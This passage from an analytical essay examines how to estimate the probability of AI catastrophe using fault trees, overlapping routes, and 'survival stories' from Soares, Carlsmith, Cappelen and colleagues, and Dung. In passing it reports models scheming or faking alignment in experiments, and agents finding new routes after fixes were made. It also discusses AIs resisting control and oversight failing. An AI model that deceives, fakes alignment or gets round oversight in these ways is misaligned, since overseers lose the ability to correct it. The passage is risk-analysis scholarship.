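| Influence-seekers and a sudden breakdown | A, I, P, R | A shock strikes while society depends on the systems |
| Accumulated harms | A (held jointly), I, F | The harms reinforce one another, and something triggers collapse |

Every scenario is a conjunction, and adding more scenarios doesn't make any one of them less demanding. A appears in all six and I in at least five. A critic who could show that people will always keep AI systems away from anything capable of mass harm, or that humanity would recover from any AI disaster, would defeat nearly the whole table at once. (Soares's case for ruin is disjunctive in another sense, since it concerns the many things survival requires.)

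Either claim would be hard to establish. Sotala lists many ways for an AI to gain power, including through owners who give power away. Recovery would have to be possible from a slow loss of control as well as from a sudden disaster, and people may not agree that the slow loss is happening.

### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

Listing routes can mislead as badly as listing stages, an error called the reverse multiple-stage fallacy. Even small errors in the estimate for each route can produce it. For example, 20 independent routes at a seemingly cautious 3% each give a total probability of 46%. If the correct figure for each was 0.5%, the total should have been 9.5%.

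The error is hard to notice because the difference between 0.5% and 3% feels small, and people who avoid extreme probabilities are especially prone to it. The students gave higher totals when they judged causes of death separately, which suggests another reason for caution, since each new route brings more possible cases to mind.

An argument for AI catastrophe can be disjunctive even if catastrophe is unlikely. Six routes with a probability of 0.1% each, for example, can't add up to more than 0.6%. Many people who call the argument disjunctive never give numbers and let the listener infer that catastrophe must be probable.

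A list can also become long because its author divides the routes finely. Sotala's table of alternatives has headings for the AI's level of advantage, the source of its abilities, how it gains autonomy, and whether there is one AI or several. Choosing one entry under each of these headings gives 324 combinations. It would make no sense to treat these as independent routes, because many differ in only one detail. Sotala doesn't do so, but if someone did and gave each a probability of 1%, the probability of at least one occurring would be 96%. Bales makes the same point with the extreme example of dividing the harm from disinformation into disinformation spread on Monday, on Tuesday and so on.

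Real cases are harder to judge. A commenter on *What failure looks like* argued that AI risk is too disjunctive for one story to cover most of it, and added five scenarios. In one, AI-powered propaganda makes everyone effectively insane. In another, AI systems merge until a single one controls a whole economy and then turns on humanity. Christiano replied that merging would worsen the risks he had already described, while propaganda was a different problem. The commenter took nearly the opposite view, that propaganda was an extreme case of optimising what we can measure and merging was a separate problem.

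Two people could agree on every fact about propaganda and still disagree on how many routes there are. A sound total should be the same whether the propaganda scenario has its own entry or forms part of a broader one.

But people tend not to notice when alternatives are left out, as with the diagram of reasons a car might not start. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* recommends exhaustive taxonomies as a way to map a future that nobody can know directly, and they are a sensible remedy for this tendency. A long list is useful for finding neglected dangers, provided that nobody treats its length as evidence that the total risk is high.

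### Adding routes that overlap

Scenarios can overlap because one leads to another. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) describes four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage and stresses that they aren't mutually exclusive. An AI that gradually acquired power might later find a way to become far more capable. Christiano likewise expects the sudden breakdown he describes to grow out of a world in which measures have already drifted from their purpose. Adding separate probability estimates for each scenario therefore counts some futures twice.

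The rule for "or" removes the double counting by subtracting the overlap. With three or more routes this becomes awkward, because it requires subtracting the overlap between every pair, adding back the overlap among every three, and so on. It is simpler to put the routes in some order and count each one only in futures where no route earlier in the order leads to catastrophe.

For the proxy-gaming tree with independent premises, H at 10% and everything else at 50%, this gives:

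| Route | Counted separately | Counted only if the earlier routes are closed |
|---|---|---|
| A, I and F | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| A, I, P and R | 6.25% | 3.1% |
| A, I and H | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Total | 21.25% (too high) | 16.6% |

The route through P and R contributes only half its probability because F also holds in half of those futures, which are already counted under an earlier route. If P and R came first, that route would contribute the full 6.25%. The order affects each route's contribution but not the total, which is always 16.6%, so the figures in the last column don't measure how important each route is.

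Overlap matters much more when the premises share a cause. In the common-cause example, the route through F has a probability of 36.5% and the route through P and R has a probability of 32.8%. Adding them gives 69.3%, far above the correct 39.8%. When one route holds, the other usually does too, so the route through P and R adds only 3.3 percentage points to the route through F.

A safety measure that closes one route may prevent few catastrophes if another route is usually open at the same time. Sienicki and Sienicki advise checking for alternative routes and shared weaknesses before claiming that a safeguard has reduced the overall risk.

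Forecasters who can't estimate the overlap can still use the limits on a disjunction, which here put the total probability between 12.5% and 21.25%. As long as every route needs A and I, adding more routes can't raise the total above 25%.

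## Starting from survival instead of catastrophe

The fault tree for proxy gaming also describes how people avoid catastrophe. Negate every premise and swap each "and" with an "or", and the conditions for catastrophe become the conditions for survival:

Catastrophe: A and I and ((P and R) or F)

Survival: not A, or not I, or (not F and (not P or not R))

If the premises are independent and each has a probability of 50%, the first line has a probability of 15.6% and the second has the remaining 84.4%. "Survival" here means only that a proxy-gaming system doesn't cause a catastrophe.

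If catastrophe requires every premise to hold, survival requires only one to fail. But if any one of several pathways is enough for catastrophe, survival requires avoiding them all. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all humans into five pathways, according to whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether it was a state, another institution, an individual or an AI. The five pathways cover every case, so survival requires preventing all of them, which they call tautological. Survival can still be likely. If each pathway has an independent probability of 1%, the probability of avoiding all five is about 95%.

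Although the logic is symmetrical, people tend to list different factors depending on where they start. Someone who asks how AI could cause a catastrophe may think of deception, copied weights and access to weapons, while someone who asks how humanity could survive may think of treaties, careful companies and scientific barriers, none of which appears among the five premises.

### Soares's list of things that must go right

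Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, starts from survival and argues that it requires many things to go right. He puts the probability of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%, because a failure in any of several places would be enough to cause it. Some readers had thought he held the opposite view, that ruin would happen only in a narrow set of circumstances that humanity would somehow bring about.

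He sorts the requirements into three groups. The state of the world must allow someone to use AI to prevent disaster. For example, a leading organisation must have enough time, and governments must not interfere. Researchers must solve alignment and notice every lethal problem early enough to deal with it. The organisation must also work well. Its managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology.

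The three groups contain 16 requirements, and Soares says the list is incomplete. If humanity had an independent 80% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting all 16 would be 2.8%. Soares rejects this calculation because he thinks the requirements are strongly correlated through humanity's general competence, so a world that can meet one is more likely to meet the others.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is very competent and meets each requirement with a probability of 98%. Otherwise, it meets each with a probability of 60%. The overall probability of meeting any one requirement is then about 64%, and multiplying the probabilities for all 16 as if they were independent gives less than 0.1%. The correct probability of meeting all 16 is 7.3%, almost all of it from the case where humanity is very competent. Soares makes the same point when he says that however many problems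 he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks that chance is small, partly because of how badly the US government handled COVID-19. His figure of more than 90% therefore depends much more on this judgement than on the length of his list.

Soares also allows some requirements to replace others, so very good technical solutions, for example, might make up for a badly run team. One commenter objected that the model assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. In terms of the five premises, this treats A and I as nearly certain once alignment has failed. If humanity had a 90% chance of missing a requirement, but a rogue AI then had only a 50% chance of winning, the risk would be 45%.

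### Three requirements and Carlsmith's reply

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gives a much shorter list to show what a conjunctive account of survival looks like. To reach 2070 alive, humanity needs:

- at least 20 years to prepare;
- a fairly easy alignment problem;
- a research culture that is competent and takes alignment seriously.

Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares says the numbers aren't his own.

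Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that humanity doesn't strictly need to meet all three requirements. It might survive even if AI arrived within 20 years, and a less competent research community might still solve an easy version of the problem. If meeting all three guaranteed survival, and humanity had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one wasn't met, its total chance of survival would be about 46%.

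That assumption could fail too, because humanity might have 20 years, an easy problem and a good research culture, and still lose control through carelessness. If the three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, 22.5% is too high an estimate of the chance of survival. The product equals that chance only if the conditions are both necessary and sufficient, or if the two errors happen to cancel out.

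### The same fallacy in reverse

Pessimists who list many things that must go right may be making the mistake that Yudkowsky attributed to sceptics. One common argument for pessimism is that an AI can seem safe while it is weak but turn out to be dangerous once it is too strong to correct. Suppose 24 things change between those two stages, and the AI's good behaviour has to survive each change. Even if it has a 95% chance of surviving each one, which sounds generous, its chance of surviving all 24 is only 29%. A forecaster who believes the overall chance is 90% would have to give each change about 99.6%, which few people would feel comfortable doing.

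Someone could once have used the same reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that no program would ever make pictures people enjoy, because it would have to learn what hands look like, what birds look like, which colours go together, and so on. Image generators exist because a single learning process can teach a program all of these things, so a program that learns some of them is likely to learn the rest.

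Safe behaviour might carry over in the same way, but the analogy doesn't establish that it does in AI. How developers handle smaller problems is better evidence. A team that repeatedly prevents faults before they appear gives us some reason to think it would also prevent a disastrous one, and more reason than a team that finds each fault only after it has caused trouble. OpenAI's repairs in early July 2026 were less reassuring, because it closed the routes its agents had used and they found others within days.

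### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival, but they list alternative ways humanity could survive, whereas Soares lists requirements for survival. They begin with a simple argument from two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. In each of their four survival stories, one of the premises is false.

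In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this will happen, because more computing power has brought steady progress and AI may soon help improve itself. They also argue that destroying humanity may not require superintelligence, since millions of AIs with roughly human ability might be enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons.

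A *cultural plateau* is a lasting worldwide ban on research that would make AI dangerously powerful. Such a ban is hard to achieve because each country and company gains by continuing the research while the others stop. An accident might persuade them all to stop, as the *Hindenburg* disaster helped to end the airship industry. But the ban would have to last for the thousands of years that Cappelen and colleagues consider, and none of their examples of people learning from accidents has lasted close to that long.

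*Alignment* means that humanity survives because the goals of powerful AIs give them no reason to destroy it. This doesn't require the AIs to love us. An AI that cared only about obscure mathematics might leave people alone, although it could still compete with them for resources or resist their attempts to control it. Developers would have little use for such an AI and would probably build others.

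In the remaining story, *oversight*, some powerful AIs do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. Cappelen and colleagues object that every safeguard has some chance of failing, and small risks add up. A risk of 0.1% a year leaves a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years. But this calculation assumes that the risk in each year is independent. If there is instead a 90% chance that oversight is perfectly secure and a 10% chance that it is flawed, with a yearly risk of 1%, the risk in the first year is still 0.1%. The chance of surviving 1,000 years, however, is about 90%. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that risks build up in this way only if they aren't perfectly correlated.

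They estimate the probability of destruction by multiplying the probabilities that each of the four stories fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, with humanity destroyed only if all four land tails. The table shows the results for five imaginary people.

| Chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
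|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

Someone who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance gets a risk between about 32% and 81%. The paper gives 24% for the lower figure, which is roughly what five stories would produce. The optimist's chance of survival is 99.99% and the pessimist's is 34.4%, so the optimist's is about three times as high. The paper says it is 6,561 times as high, but that is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's.

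### A conjunction that supports worry

Catastrophe is a conjunction here, as it is for Carlsmith, because all four survival stories must fail. Yet Cappelen and colleagues use this method to argue that the risk is substantial, at least 5%. Bentham's Bulldog used the same structure, with five ways to avoid catastrophe, and estimated the risk at 2.6%.

Starting from survival changes who has to defend a claim. Vredenburgh observes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that people debating AI usually assume humanity will survive and then ask how likely a catastrophe is. Someone using the survival-story method instead assumes that powerful AI will destroy humanity unless something prevents it, and asks what that might be. An optimist can no longer just call stories of destruction speculative, since a survival story such as a worldwide ban lasting thousands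 of years is speculative too. This is a useful corrective, but it doesn't show that a high risk is the right starting point.

The moderate optimist's figure also depends on the number of stories. A fifth story at even odds would halve it to 3.1%, so if Yudkowsky is right about long lists of moderate probabilities, this method will also tend to produce estimates that are too low.

Cappelen and colleagues support their 5% figure with a simple calculation. If the two plateau stories together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, then alignment and oversight together need at least a 75% chance to keep the risk below 5%. They say this forces optimists into "quite strong attitudes". But alignment and oversight reach 75% together if alignment has a 50% chance of succeeding and oversight has a 50% chance if alignment fails. An optimist who accepts the 80% for plateaus therefore doesn't need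 much confidence in either alignment or oversight.

A stronger reason for worry is that the stories may fail together. Cappelen and colleagues point out that if AIs are in conflict with humanity over resources or control, they will also be harder to oversee. If oversight has only a 20% chance of working once alignment has failed, the moderate optimist's risk estimate rises from 6.25% to 10%.

Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, disputes the inputs from the optimistic side, arguing that Cappelen and colleagues haven't shown even a 90% chance of alignment to be unreasonable. Countries favour their own citizens and come into conflict with others, but those facts alone don't show that a very powerful country would destroy humanity. Similarly, a father may want some money and power for his children's sake without wanting as much as he can get. Svarc also notes that about half of the failures in a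 list Cappelen and colleagues cite predate the training method they criticise.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter one another because they can do each other serious damage, but people might be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. They add that they meant only to argue for a lower probability of alignment, not to prove that it will fail, and they cite newer experiments in which models schemed or pretended to be aligned. The dispute greatly affects the total risk. If alignment has a 90% chance and the other three stories have even odds, the risk is 1.25%, compared with their 5%.

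### Dung's two bounds

The philosopher Leonard Dung likes the method but argues that it tends to overestimate the risk, because people can survive in ways that aren't on the list. His main example is a world with many superhuman AIs, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. People could survive this way even if all the AIs had bad goals. Similarly, he argues, no human being has yet destroyed humanity because no individual has the means and large groups find it hard to coordinate.

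Cappelen and colleagues had mentioned this possibility in the paper, as an extreme case of oversight. Dung thinks it fits poorly in that category, since humans may have lost control of some of these AIs entirely. He also argues that stretching a category, or adding one called "any other way of surviving", doesn't solve the problem. A forecaster who has never thought of AIs checking one another can't have allowed for it when estimating the chance that oversight works, even if the definition technically includes it.

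Dung concludes that the survival-story method gives an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. A chain of premises like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound, because it leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Dung proposes using both methods. A forecaster can raise the lower bound by adding routes, without counting any future twice, and reduce the upper bound by adding ways to survive. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

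In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound, and they are willing to add a fifth story about many AIs. A 20% chance of that story succeeding after the other four had failed would lower the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 5%. They are unsure how safe a world with many AIs would be, because the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, and those with good goals might be weaker than the rest.

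They doubt that the missing stories matter much. Suppose you estimate how likely a friend is to come to your party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. You may have left something out, but if your friend doesn't come, the reason will probably be on your list.

The party analogy makes the task look easier than it is. We have seen people miss parties, so we know the usual reasons, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive powerful AI. Even experienced mechanics gave too little weight to the causes missing from a diagram of why a car won't start, and they knew far more about cars than anyone knows about surviving powerful AI.

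### When the bounds hold

The upper bound requires each survival story to prevent catastrophe whenever it comes true. The full calculation is:

P(catastrophe) = P(all stories fail) × P(catastrophe | all fail) + P(some story succeeds) × P(catastrophe | some story succeeds)

The survival-story method assumes that P(catastrophe | all fail) is 1 and that P(catastrophe | some story succeeds) is 0. Dung objects that 1 is too high, because humanity may survive in a way nobody listed. The 0 may also be too low. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over the race to build AI without building a powerful one. AI would then have reached a plateau, and humanity might still be destroyed.

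The moderate optimist gives the plateau stories a combined chance of 75%. If 2% of those futures ended in such a war, that would add 1.5 percentage points to the risk, and the total could then be 7.75%, above the supposed upper bound of 6.25%. One could reply that the war wouldn't count as destruction *by* AI. That would keep the bound valid but leave out a danger many readers would want to include.

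Misjudged probabilities can make either bound wrong. Carlsmith's 5.1% isn't a true lower bound if he overestimated the later premises. Likewise, the strong optimist's 0.01% isn't a reliable upper bound if 90% is too high for each story. If the correct figure for each were 70%, the risk would be about 0.8%, or 81 times the supposed maximum.

Adding stories, as Dung recommends, gives forecasters more chances to make such errors. Suppose someone adds ten unlikely ways to survive and gives each a 10% chance, when the right figure is 1%. The moderate optimist's upper bound falls to 2.2%, although it should fall only to 5.7%.

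The two bounds must also describe the same outcome. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070 and covers only AIs that seek power, whereas the survival stories cover thousands of years and include misuse by terrorists. A risk range from his 5.1% to the moderate optimist's 6.25% would be far too precise, because the two figures come from different people answering different questions.

Crossed bounds show an error only when one person accepts both sets of inputs. Soares's 77% is far above the moderate optimist's 6.25%, but that only shows that the two disagree. Even if a forecaster's bounds don't cross, both could be wrong, for example because the same excessive fear of AI raised them.

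### Bounds for the five premises

The two-sided method adds nothing if one list is the negation of the other, because the two probabilities then add up to 100%. The bounds are useful when the forecaster looks separately for conditions that would almost certainly be enough for catastrophe and conditions that would almost certainly prevent it.

For proxy gaming, a cautious lower bound on the probability of catastrophe is the probability that all five premises hold, which leaves out the disputed route through F alone. The upper bound counts only the two safest ways to survive. Either the system never gets enough reach, or people can recover from the harm. Catastrophe then requires both enough reach (A) and harm that people cannot recover from (I), whatever happens at the correction stage.

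| | Lower bound (all five premises) | Two-route tree | Upper bound (A and I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises independent, 50% each | 3.1% | 15.6% | 25% |
| One common cause, 50% each | 29.5% | 39.8% | 41% |

The two ranges don't overlap. Someone who is sure every premise has a 50% probability but doesn't know whether the premises share a cause can't rely on either range.

Comparing the two kinds of list can also reveal gaps in both. In none of the four survival stories do people simply recover, as they would if premise I were false, although Cappelen and colleagues do imagine the survivors of a disaster banning AI. The five premises leave out Dung's possibility that other AIs stop the dangerous one. Even if a system had great reach, kept its goal and defeated every human attempt to correct it, a rival AI could disable it before it did permanent harm. If this happened in 20% of the futures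 where A and I would otherwise lead to catastrophe, the upper bound for independent premises would fall from 25% to 20%. The lower bound would also fall, because the five premises would no longer guarantee a catastrophe. If the same 20% applied there, it would drop from 3.1% to 2.5%.

The method can also help a forecaster find an inconsistency. Suppose someone gives each of the five premises even odds, for a lower bound of 3.1%. Starting from survival, they then estimate a 90% chance that people will keep such a system from getting dangerous reach, an 80% chance that people will correct it in time if that fails, and a 50% chance that people will recover if both fail. The upper bound is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1%, which is below the lower bound.

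The conflict comes from A, which has a probability of 50% in the first set of answers and 10% in the second. The range becomes 0.6% to 1% if the forecaster settles on 10%, and 3.1% to 5% if they settle on 50%. To choose between 10% and 50%, they would need evidence about how much access developers give to AI systems and how much those systems can gain for themselves.
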